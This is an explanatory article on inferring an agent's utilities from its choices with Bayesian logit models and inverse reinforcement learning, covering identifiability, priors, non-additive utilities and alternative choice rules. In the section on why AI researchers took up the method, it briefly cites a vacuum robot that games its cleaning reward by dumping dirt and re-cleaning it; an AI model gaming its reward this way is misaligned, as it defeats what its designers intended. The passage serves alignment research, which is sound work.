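# Inferring an agent's utilities from its choices with a Bayesian choice model, and when the answer is not identifiable

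## Learning what an agent wants from what it chooses

Preference inference means working out what an agent values from the choices it makes. In the Bayesian version, a learner (a person or a program) starts with some idea of what the agent might value, assumes a rule that links values to choices, watches the agent choose, and revises the idea. The agent may be a shopper, a highway department or a language model. The inference is difficult because agents with quite different values can make the same choices.

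Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) give a simple example in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Alice can choose one of three boxed lunches: an eggplant sandwich with a cookie, a turkey sandwich with a slice of cake, or a tuna sandwich with an apple. She takes the eggplant sandwich and the cookie. This suggests that she likes eggplant sandwiches a lot, since no other box had one. But no other box had a cookie either, so she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie.

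The three boxes are Alice's menu, the set of options available to her in a single choice. A feature is a property of an option that can matter to her, such as "contains a cookie". Utility is a number for how much she values an option or a feature. Jern and colleagues take the utility of a box to be the sum of the utilities of the things in it, with negative numbers for things she would rather avoid. An onlooker sees the menu and the choice, but not the utilities.

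A choice rule connects Alice's utilities to her choices by giving the probability that she takes each option, for any menu and any set of utilities. It uses probabilities because people do not reliably take what they like best, and because they have reasons that an observer cannot see. The most common rule is the logit rule, which makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility.

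Suppose there are only three possibilities: Alice cares only about cookies, only about eggplant, or about nothing in any of the boxes. The onlooker's probabilities for these before seeing the choice are the prior. The probability of the observed choice under each possibility is the likelihood. The onlooker multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled results are the posterior, the onlooker's probabilities after seeing the choice.

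| What Alice cares about | Prior | Likelihood of her choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Eggplant | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Nothing in the boxes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The onlooker has learned that Alice probably cares about what is in the box. But cookies are still three times as probable as eggplant, just as they were before she chose, so the conclusion that she wanted the cookie comes from the prior and not from evidence about Alice. That conclusion may still be sensible, since, as Jern and colleagues point out, a prior can include the general knowledge that people tend to like cookies more than eggplant.

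### Where the method came from

Economists worked on this problem long before roboticists did. In the 1930s they assumed that consumers maximise utility but could not measure it reliably, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from what people buy. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. In its basic form, this theory of revealed preference does not allow for chance, so a shopper who buys tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday, with the same prices and budget, looks inconsistent.

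Under the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, an agent picks each option with some probability, and the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. In 1964 the economist Daniel McFadden turned this into a statistical tool. As McFadden recalls in *Daniel L. McFadden*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, a graduate student named Phoebe Cottingham had data on how the California Department of Transportation routed its freeways and wanted to study how this bureaucracy, the agent in this case, made decisions. McFadden built her a model based on Luce's axiom and then showed how it fitted the economic theory of choice. Economists have since used the same kind of model to study how people travel, which jobs they take, which cars they buy and how many children they have.

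McFadden's approach splits utility into two parts so that choices that look random can still fit a theory of maximisation. The researcher can write down one part of an option's utility, up to some unknown parameters, and treats the rest as random (Train 2009, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*). On this reading, Alice always takes the box that is best for her at that moment, and she looks erratic because the onlooker can't see everything that affects her choice.

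Computer scientists approached the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies a reward function that scores each step an agent takes, and the program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng worked out methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found the same problem as in the example of Alice's lunch, and called it degeneracy. For any observed behaviour, many different reward functions would make it optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that picks a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives.

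Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form in 2007. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that they replaced the heuristic with an explicit prior over reward functions and assumed a "noisily expert" actor, which chooses actions by the logit rule according to their value.

By then economists had extended McFadden's models to sequences of choices, and the two fields had converged, though few researchers had noticed. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of sequential choice and a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model. Economists assume the agent responds to passing private reasons, while computer scientists assume it earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. Both explanations give the same choice probabilities, so we could not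 tell which is true from any record of behaviour, however long.

Psychologists, meanwhile, were asking how ordinary people infer each other's tastes from their choices. Some earlier work proposed rules of thumb. In 1965 Jones and Davis suggested that a choice is especially informative about a feature that the rejected options lack. This is a good rule, but it applies equally to Alice's eggplant and to her cookie. Jern and colleagues also object that there is no complete list of such rules and no way to settle conflicts between them. More recently, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), among others, proposed that observers do something close to the Bayesian calculation. They expect others to choose what brings them more utility, and use that expectation to reason backwards from choices to utilities. The rules of thumb and their exceptions then follow from the choice rule.

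### Why AI researchers took it up

People are bad at writing down what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They repeat an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which the best policy for a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. Driving is a more practical case. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), observe that it may be hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade off the things that matter on the road. A competent driver can still demonstrate the trade-off. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) expresses the general hope that a robot might infer from people's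 actions what they want but "cannot perfectly explicate".

The robot's goal should be for the person to get what they want, and it uses the inferred utilities to find out what that is. It should not adopt the person's reward function as its own. Someone's behaviour in the morning may reveal a desire for coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the robot should not want coffee for itself.

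The ambiguity matters because inferred utilities are useful for situations nobody has observed yet, where two explanations of the same past choices can imply different choices. If a robot only ever fetches Alice the same lunch from the same menu, it can bring her the eggplant and the cookie without knowing which one she wants. But if the deli starts packing the eggplant with an apple instead, the robot can't tell whether she would still want that lunch.

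### Three ways to be left without an answer

Identifiability has an exact definition. Fix a choice rule and the collection of menus that the agent could face. Two sets of utilities, $u$ and $u'$, are indistinguishable if they give every observable choice the same probability:

$$P(o \mid M, u) = P(o \mid M, u') \quad \text{for every menu } M \text{ and every option } o \text{ in } M.$$

A quantity, such as the utility of a cookie, is identifiable if indistinguishable sets of utilities never disagree about it. When they do disagree, data of that kind cannot help. Write $D$ for all the choices observed so far. Since $u$ and $u'$ give $D$ the same likelihood, Bayes's rule leaves their relative probability where it began:

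$$\frac{P(u \mid D)}{P(u' \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid u)}{P(D \mid u')} \times \frac{P(u)}{P(u')} = \frac{P(u)}{P(u')}.$$

Suppose the deli only offers the eggplant and the cookie together in a box. Alice might give eggplant a utility of 3 and the cookie 0, or the other way round, or eggplant 5 and the cookie −2. In every case the box is worth 3 to her and she takes it equally often, so no number of choices would show whether she likes cookies. Jern and colleagues give a smaller example, in which someone picks a bag holding candies X and A over a bag holding X and B. Because X is in both bags, an onlooker whose average estimate of X's utility was 1.40 before the choice still has an average estimate of 1.40 afterwards.

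A new menu can break the tie. Suppose the deli offers eggplant with an apple or turkey with a cookie, and Alice takes the turkey and the cookie. With the numbers from the table and the logit rule, the probability that she wants cookies rises from 0.68 to 0.89, and the probability that she wants eggplant falls from 0.23 to 0.04. So whether utilities are identifiable depends on the menus and the choice rule.

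Having too little data is a different problem. Once the deli mixes its boxes, Alice's choices do reflect the separate effects of eggplant and cookie, but she is a little erratic, so the onlooker will still be unsure after three lunches. More lunches will narrow the posterior, though it can take discouragingly many. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies agents who choose between uncertain prospects, where each choice depends on both how likely the agent thinks the outcomes are and how much it values them. Adding choices whose odds the agent already knows makes the utilities identifiable in principle, because those choices don't depend on unknown beliefs. Yet in simulations with realistic numbers of choices, swapping in such choices while holding the total fixed narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. Statisticians call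 a quantity like this weakly identified. The posterior can therefore be wide even when the utilities are identifiable, and a feasible study may not collect enough data to narrow it.

The learner's choice model may also be misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the agent really chooses. Evans (2015), in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, stresses that choices depend on beliefs and plans as well as preferences. Suppose Alice takes the tuna every day because the boxes are mislabelled and she thinks the cookie is in with it. An onlooker who assumes that she knows what she is getting will grow more certain that she loves tuna, or possibly apples. Here extra data makes the inference worse, because the posterior concentrates on a wrong answer and looks just like one that is concentrating on the right answer.

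Even a helpful agent can break the learner's assumptions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person pursues their goal efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot what one values, and they advise designers to expect people to depart from it. For example, someone might open a cupboard only to show a robot where the spare coffee is. A robot that assumes they are pursuing their own goal could wrongly infer that they want coffee.

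Good predictions do not rule out misspecification either. In the early 1970s McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco to forecast how many would use BART, a rail system then under construction. The official forecast was about 15% of work trips. McFadden's was 6.3%, and in 1975 the true figure was 6.2%. But McFadden, looking back in Access Magazine, admits that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep taking the bus. A planner who used the inferred taste for walking to decide where to put the station car parks could not have detected this error from the accuracy of the overall forecast.

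These problems need different solutions, and solving one can make another worse. Observing more choices from the same menus fixes only a shortage of data. Resolving non-identifiability requires new menus or another source of information, such as asking Alice. Fixing misspecification requires a better model of how she chooses, which is usually a more flexible one. If the onlooker allows that Alice may be wrong about what is in the boxes, there are more ways to explain the same choice of lunch, and utilities that were identifiable under the simpler model may no longer be identifiable.

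Each kind of evidence addresses only some of these problems. Proofs can establish what unlimited data would determine under stated assumptions. Simulations can measure how much of this a realistic number of choices recovers, and how much error a wrong choice rule causes, because the experimenter sets the true utilities. Experiments with human observers test whether people infer preferences as the Bayesian model does. Fits to the choices of real consumers and language models test whether the inferred utilities predict further choices, but there is usually no independent record of the true utilities to check them against.

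## The Bayesian choice model

### From features to choice probabilities

To turn the reasoning about Alice's lunch into a calculation, the learner lists the features that might matter and writes each option as a string of ones and zeros. If the features are eggplant, turkey, tuna, cookie, cake and apple, in that order, the box Alice took is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the turkey box is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Write $x_{jk}$ for the $k$th entry in the description of option $j$, and $u_k$ for the utility of feature $k$. The utility of the whole option is

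$$U_j = \sum_k u_k x_{jk}.$$

The learner could instead give each box its own utility, but those utilities wouldn't help when the deli offers a new box. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues give this as the reason economists assign utilities to features in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*. A utility for cookies applies to any box with a cookie in it, but the learner has to assume that a cookie adds the same utility whatever else is in the box.

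The logit rule turns these utilities into probabilities. For a menu $M$,

$$P(j \mid M, u) = \frac{e^{\alpha U_j}}{\sum_{k \in M} e^{\alpha U_k}}.$$

The sensitivity $\alpha$ determines how closely choices follow utilities. If one of two boxes is worth 1 more than the other, the agent takes the better box half the time when $\alpha = 0$, 73% when $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99% when $\alpha = 5$.

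The exponential gives every option a positive score, even an option with negative utility. Jern and colleagues also considered a rule that makes an option's probability proportional to the utility itself. If the options are two electric shocks with utilities of −1 and −2, that rule gives the more painful shock a probability of 2/3, so they had to modify the rule before they could use it.

The agent's sensitivity can depend on how long it has to decide, as in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021). With no time, its choices reflect only initial biases, such as which option is most noticeable, so an observer can't infer utilities from them. With unlimited time, it always takes the best option. An observer who ignores decision time could therefore mistake a hurried choice for a sign of weak preference.

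When the learner sees several choices, $c_1, \dots, c_N$ from menus $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the likelihoods multiply:

$$P(D \mid u) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(c_n \mid M_n, u).$$

Evidence can build up quickly this way. Lucas and colleagues apply the model to an experiment in which a squirrel puppet takes five red discs from a box of 38 toys. One hypothesis is that the puppet has no preference, and a second is that it values a red disc 2 units more than a blue flower, with $\alpha = 1$. If every toy is a red disc, the choices are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the learner finds out nothing. If half the toys are red discs and the rest blue flowers, the five choices are 17 times as probable under the second hypothesis. If only 18% are red discs, the choices are about 480 times as probable under the second hypothesis.

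We can multiply the probabilities of the choices only if the choices are independent given the utilities. A puppet that wanted a matching set would violate this assumption, because each red disc it picked would make another red disc more attractive.

Finally, Bayes's rule combines the likelihood with the prior $p(u)$:

$$p(u \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid u)\, p(u)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(D) = \int P(D \mid u)\, p(u)\, du.$$

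The denominator is the probability of the choices averaged over everything the agent might want. Jern and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a bag of four candies over a bag of one. Almost anyone who likes candy would do that, so the likelihood is close to the average for any plausible utilities, and the posterior differs little from the prior. If someone picks a single candy X over a bag of four others, the choice is improbable unless they like X a lot, so the posterior changes a lot.

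### Where the logit rule comes from

We can derive the logit rule from McFadden's picture of an agent who always takes the best option. Let the total for box $j$ be $T_j = U_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is the part hidden from the learner, such as how fresh the bread looks today. Assume that these hidden influences are independent and that each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side:

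$$P(\varepsilon_j \le t) = \exp\left(-e^{-\alpha t}\right).$$

Write $w_j = e^{\alpha U_j}$. The total $T_j$ falls below $t$ when $\varepsilon_j$ falls below $t - U_j$, so

$$P(T_j \le t) = \exp\left(-w_j e^{-\alpha t}\right).$$

Alice takes box $i$ if every other total falls below $T_i$. The influences are independent, so the probabilities for the other boxes multiply and their exponents add:

$$P(\text{all others} \le t) = \exp\left(-S e^{-\alpha t}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j.$$

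Now multiply this by the probability density of $T_i$ at $t$, and integrate over all values of $t$:

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \alpha w_i e^{-\alpha t} \exp\left(-w_i e^{-\alpha t}\right) \exp\left(-S e^{-\alpha t}\right) dt.$$

Substituting $z = e^{-\alpha t}$ gives

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty w_i e^{-(w_i + S) z}\, dz = \frac{w_i}{w_i + S} = \frac{e^{\alpha U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha U_j}},$$

which is the logit rule.

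The derivation works because the largest of several Gumbel totals also has a Gumbel distribution. A choice among ten boxes can then be treated as a choice between one box and the best of the other nine. Bierlaire organises the proof this way in *Derivation of the logit model*, and also gives the standard deviation of the hidden influences as $\pi/(\alpha\sqrt{6})$, or about $1.28/\alpha$. The hidden influences therefore vary less when the sensitivity $\alpha$ is higher.

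The chapter *Logit* (2009) in Train's textbook credits McFadden with proving in 1974 that choices follow the logit formula only if the unobserved part of utility has a Gumbel distribution. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, adds that the proof needs a further technical condition on that unobserved part.

Luce derived the same formula without hidden influences, using only his axiom of constant odds and the assumption that the agent has some chance of choosing every option. Let $z$ be any fixed option, and let $v(x)$ be the logarithm of the odds of $x$ against $z$. The odds of $x$ against $y$ are then the odds of $x$ against $z$ divided by the odds of $y$ against $z$, or $e^{v(x) - v(y)}$. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to one, the logit formula follows, with $v$ in place of $\alpha U$. A researcher can test the axiom directly by adding an option to a menu and checking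 whether the odds between the original options change.

The formula can be derived in other ways too. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay, in which it describes an agent who must give up some utility to learn about the options and chooses optimally what to learn. Which derivation applies affects what a helper should do with the inferred utilities. Suppose Alice usually takes the eggplant but took the turkey on Tuesday. The formula is consistent with hidden influences having made the turkey the better lunch for her that day, but also with her not having looked at the boxes carefully, in which case the turkey may have been a mistake.

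### One choice, worked by hand

Jern and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand. A person can choose one of three candies, A, B or X, and chooses X. Each candy has a utility of 1 or 2, the prior probability of a 2 is 0.4, and $\alpha = 1$. There are eight ways to assign utilities to the three candies.

| $u_A$ | $u_B$ | $u_X$ | Prior | Likelihood of choosing X | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
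| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.333 | 0.2160 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.576 | 0.2489 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0916 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.0916 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.096 | 0.422 | 0.1216 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.155 | 0.0447 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.064 | 0.333 | 0.0640 |

The case in which only X is worth 2 has a prior of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 and a likelihood of $e^2/(e + e + e^2) = 0.576$. Their product is 0.083. The products for all eight cases add up to 1/3, so the posterior is 0.083 / (1/3) = 0.249.

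The four cases with $u_X = 2$ have a total posterior probability of 0.556. The expected utility of X is therefore 1 × 0.444 + 2 × 0.556 = 1.556, up from 1.40 before the choice.

The expected utilities of A and B each fall from 1.40 to 1.32, so the sum of the three stays at 4.20. The cases in which all three candies have the same utility keep their prior probabilities. The choice is evidence that this person likes X more than A or B, but it provides no evidence about whether they like candy.

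Other menus give weaker evidence about X:

| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Expected utility of X | Probability that X has the highest utility, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 | 0.62 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| X | A | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 | 0.77 |

In the first row X is in both bags, so the factor $e^{u_X}$ appears in every term of the logit rule and cancels:

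$$\frac{e^{u_X + u_A}}{e^{u_X + u_A} + e^{u_X + u_B}} = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}}.$$

Judging how strongly a choice supports a liking for X requires the denominator of Bayes's rule as well as the probability of the choice given that liking. If X has the highest utility, the person chooses it over A alone with probability 0.59, but over both A and B with probability only 0.42, because there are more ways to choose something else. Without the denominator, choosing X over two alternatives would therefore count as weaker evidence of liking X than choosing it over one.

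The learner also has to decide whether "likes X" means that X has a high expected utility or that X is likely to be the best option. The two right-hand columns of the table put the menus in the same order, but these measures can disagree when the options are unpleasant. Jern and colleagues replace the candies with electric shocks, each with a utility of −1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. If someone accepts shocks A and X together to avoid B, the expected utility of X is −1.24. If someone accepts X alone when A alone or B alone was available, it is lower, at −1.25, but X is more likely to be the mildest of the three for that person (0.81 against 0.79).

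If utilities can take any value, the sum over eight cases becomes an integral. This integral usually has no exact solution, so learners approximate it by sampling.

### Choosing a prior

The usual prior gives each feature's utility an independent normal distribution. Jern and colleagues use a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for candies, so they assume that people like nearly all candy. Lucas and colleagues use a mean of zero for toys, which makes liking and disliking equally probable. Because the distributions are independent, evidence about eggplant sandwiches does not change the estimate for apples unless the two compete in a choice. The standard deviation sets how strong preferences tend to be relative to the noise. A learner with a very small standard deviation will attribute most choices to chance.

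Normal priors also tend to spread utility across features. Suppose Alice's choices show that eggplant and a cookie are worth 3 together, but not how much each is worth. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an even split of 1.5 each is about 9.5 times as probable as eggplant 3 and cookie 0. The learner will conclude that she probably likes both, though her choices don't support that over the alternatives.

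A sparse prior suits a world in which most features don't matter. One example is the Laplacian prior, with density proportional to $e^{-|u|/b}$, which has a sharper peak at zero and thicker tails than the normal. Under this prior, the even split and the all-eggplant answer are equally probable. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests a normal or Laplacian prior for problems in which most situations carry negligible reward. It also proves that Ng and Russell's 2000 method, which picked a reward function by heuristic, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior if the learner sees the agent's complete policy and that policy is optimal.

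They suggest other priors for other kinds of problem. If an agent is trying to reach a goal, a few situations should have high rewards and the rest low ones, so they use a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. For an adventure game about finding treasure in a dungeon, they use a prior that links the rewards of similar situations, since it no longer matters whether the door is locked once the player has the treasure. For a learner with no idea what to expect, they suggest a uniform prior. But even a uniform prior can favor some utilities over others. If two features each have a uniform utility between −1 and 1, a box with both is much more likely to be worth about 0 than about 2.

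A hierarchical prior lets the learner use what other people chose. Each agent $a$ has utilities $u_a$ scattered around a population average $\mu$, which the learner also has to infer:

$$\mu \sim N(0, \tau^2 I), \qquad u_a \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2 I).$$

$\tau$ measures how unsure the learner is about the average, and $\sigma$ measures how much people differ. After watching a hundred customers, the deli's owner might conclude that cookies are worth about 2 on average, give or take 1, and use that as the prior for a new customer. The onlooker's prior about Alice, which favoured cookies, could reasonably come from observations like these. With such a prior, the learner may mistake someone with unusual tastes for a typical customer until that person has made enough choices to show otherwise.

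*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares two extreme versions of the choice model, one in which everyone has the same utilities and one in which each person has their own. With only a few observations, the posterior can favour the simpler, shared version even when people differ, because chance can explain small discrepancies. As choices accumulate, the differences become too regular to attribute to chance, and the posterior favours the version with individual utilities.

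Economists use the same mathematics to predict the choices of a whole population. They average the logit rule over a distribution of utilities and call the result a mixed logit model. In this model, the distribution represents how utilities vary among people, rather than the onlooker's uncertainty about Alice's utilities.

### When utilities do not simply add up

Adding up feature utilities works badly for a bicycle. Someone with a frame and no wheels wants wheels very much, and someone with two wheels already has little use for a third. Evans devotes a chapter of his thesis to such combinations and borrows standard formulas from microeconomics for them. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, set out three, for $A$ units of one good and $B$ of another, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that the learner has to infer:

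| How the goods combine | Utility |
|---|---|
| Substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda | $wA + (1-w)B$ |
| Complements, such as wheels and frames | $\min(wA,\ (1-w)B)$ |
| Cobb-Douglas, such as beach days and cruise days | $A^w B^{1-w}$ |

With $w = 1/3$, two wheels and one frame have a utility of 2/3 under the formula for complements, and so do four wheels and one frame. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, more of either good always increases utility, but each additional unit adds less.

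The same choice can lead to different predictions depending on the utility formula. In one of Bergen and colleagues' scenarios, John picks a holiday with 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over one with 4 on the beach and 2 on a cruise. The next year he can have 5 days of each, or 8 on the beach and 2 on the cruise. Suppose he makes no errors and the learner uses Bergen and colleagues' prior on $w$, which favours middling values. If beach and cruise are substitutes, his first choice shows only that $w$ is below 2/3, and he takes the 5-and-5 holiday with probability 0.68. That probability is 0.93 under the Cobb-Douglas formula and 1 if the two are complements.

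Bergen and colleagues give the learner the right formula in advance, or a prior over the candidate formulas. They do not try to explain how anyone discovers that frames need wheels. A learner could also keep the additive model and add a feature for each useful combination, such as "makes a complete bicycle". But ten features form 45 pairs, and the learner needs evidence to estimate each extra utility.

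### Red buses, blue buses and other choice rules

The best-known objection to the logit rule is that it keeps the odds between two options constant when another option is added. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. We would expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But all three options have equal utility, so the logit rule gives each a probability of 1/3. Heckman notes that each additional bus colour reduces the car's share further.

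The error comes from assuming that hidden influences are independent. If the commuter has a private reason to avoid buses one day, it applies to buses of both colours.

A learner who infers utilities from choices makes the corresponding mistake. Suppose the commuter sensibly drives on half of all days and takes each bus on a quarter of them. The odds of the car against the red bus are 2 to 1, so with $\alpha = 1$ the logit rule implies that the car is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69, more than the bus. On the old menu the same commuter appeared to be indifferent, so the inferred value of driving relative to the bus has risen only because the new menu includes a second bus of a different colour.

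Whether duplicates should count depends on the situation. In the squirrel puppet experiment, Lucas and colleagues treat each of the 38 toys as a separate option, so drawing five red discs from a box of mostly blue flowers is strong evidence of a preference. With only two options, "disc" and "flower", the proportions in the box would have made no difference. Counting duplicates makes sense for a puppet reaching into a box, where a common toy is easier to pick up, but not for a commuter choosing between two colours of bus.

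Probit, the main alternative in economics, gives the hidden influences a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one and allows them to be correlated. The correlation is needed to solve the problem, because with independent normal influences, three equally good options still get 1/3 each. Heckman lets the commuter's taste for each feature vary at random. The two buses have the same features, so their utilities rise and fall together, and if there are no other hidden influences, the car keeps its probability of 1/2. However, probit has no simple formula for the probabilities, and the integrals become difficult when there are many options.

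Nested logit keeps a simple formula by putting similar options into groups. For the buses, Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{r}},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the sensitivity between groups to the sensitivity within the bus group. When $r = 1$ the car gets 1/3, as before. As $r$ approaches 0 the car's share approaches 1/2. Somebody has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses but harder for sandwiches.

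A prior over utilities can also hide the problem. A learner that is very uncertain how the commuter feels about buses averages over someone who loves them and hardly ever drives and someone who hates them and nearly always drives. Adding a second bus colour barely changes how often either person drives, so the averaged prediction for the car stays near 1/2. After enough commutes, the learner has estimated the commuter's utilities fairly well, so there is little left to average over and the prediction drifts back towards the logit rule's mistake.

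Psychologists have a rule that drops the idea of adding up utilities altogether. In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the agent picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and rejects every option that lacks it. The agent repeats this until one option remains. If "car" and "bus" are equally important and colour hardly matters, the commuter settles on the car about half the time, then picks a colour only if the bus wins. For two options $i$ and $j$ the rule gives

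$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\text{total weight of features only } i \text{ has}}{\text{total weight of features only } i \text{ or only } j \text{ has}}.$$

*A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen, 2006) describes Tversky's example of a traveller who is indifferent between trips to Paris and Rome. A second travel agency offers the same trip to Paris with a small bonus. The traveller will always take Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, but the bonus is too small to settle the choice between Paris and Rome. If the bonus is worth a hundredth of a trip, elimination by aspects gives Paris with the bonus a probability of 1 against plain Paris and 0.502 against Rome. The logit rule cannot match this pattern, because if the odds are 99 to 1 for Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, and even between plain Paris and Rome, they must also be 99 to 1 for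 Paris with the bonus over Rome.

Under elimination by aspects, an option with every feature of its rival and one more can never lose to it, so the traveller could not choose the rival even once by mistake. Görür and colleagues therefore add a 1% chance that the agent chooses at random. The model also requires all weights to be positive, so representing Alice's dislike of tuna means inventing a feature such as "contains no tuna".

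### Features the learner has to discover

The model so far assumes that the learner knows which features might matter. Görür and colleagues drop that assumption and infer the features along with their weights. This requires a prior over tables of options and features with any number of feature columns, and they use the Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced in 2005.

The name comes from an imagined buffet with infinitely many dishes, where customers stand for options and dishes for features. Each customer takes some of the dishes that earlier customers took, with popular dishes more likely, and then tries a few new ones. Given what everyone else took, the probability that one of the $N$ customers has a particular dish is $m/N$, where $m$ is the number of other customers who took it. For example, if two of the other three trips in a set of four share a feature, the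 fourth trip has it with probability 1/2. The number of dishes that only this customer took follows a Poisson distribution with mean $c/N$, where a larger $c$ allows more features.

A learner who uses this prior assumes that the order of the options does not matter and that features occur independently of one another. The number of possible features has no upper limit, but any finite set of options has only finitely many.

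Görür and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated choices between each pair of trips in the Paris and Rome example. The method inferred one feature shared by the two Paris trips and another shared by the two Rome trips. It represented the bonus as two features with similar weights, one for each city, although the simulation used a single feature for both.

They then used real data from a 1971 experiment, in which people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. There were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. The researchers left out one of the 36 pairs at a time and predicted it from the rest. A lower score means a better prediction:

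| Model | Average prediction score |
|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 17.57 |
| Luce's rule, with no shared features | 4.66 |
| Elimination by aspects, features learned but fixed at 12 | 4.50 |
| Elimination by aspects, hand-built features for person and profession | 3.95 |
| Elimination by aspects, unlimited learned features | 3.92 |
| Perfect knowledge of the observed proportions | 2.89 |

The learned features predicted choices slightly better than the hand-built ones, but they did not look like professions. The model used between 30 and 50 features, compared with 12 in the researchers' own table. Görür and colleagues point out that different tables of features can produce the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from the data which table people used. They accept this because they want to predict choices, but it is a limitation for anyone who wants to know why people would rather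 talk to an athlete.

### From single choices to plans

Many choices matter mainly for what they lead to. Suppose Alice can eat a snack at her desk now, worth 1 to her, or walk to the deli for a lunch worth 3, and she chooses the deli. A learner who considered only immediate utility might conclude that she likes walking.

Inverse reinforcement learning handles this by replacing an option's immediate utility with its long-run value. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The long-run value of the action, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the reward now plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards:

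$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If lunch is one step away and $\gamma = 0.9$, walking is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the snack is worth 1. The logit rule then applies to these values:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, Alice walks to the deli with probability 0.85. The likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is again the product over its steps, and Bayes's rule gives a posterior over reward functions.

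The discount factor strongly affects the answer. A learner who wrongly thought $\gamma$ was 0.2 would need a lunch worth 13.5, instead of 3, to explain the same behaviour. In the standard setting, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner knows everything about the agent's situation except the reward and, in some cases, how actions lead to new states. The full likelihood also includes the probabilities of moving between states, but these are the same for every reward function and cancel out of the posterior, though they still affect $Q^*$.

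Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. Alice violates the first assumption if she tries a new deli out of curiosity, and the second if she gets bored with eggplant.

The agent in this model makes errors, but it values each action as if it would never make another, because $Q^*$ assumes perfect behaviour from the next step onwards. In the economic model of sequential choice that Kang discusses, the agent instead takes into account the passing reasons that will affect its later choices.

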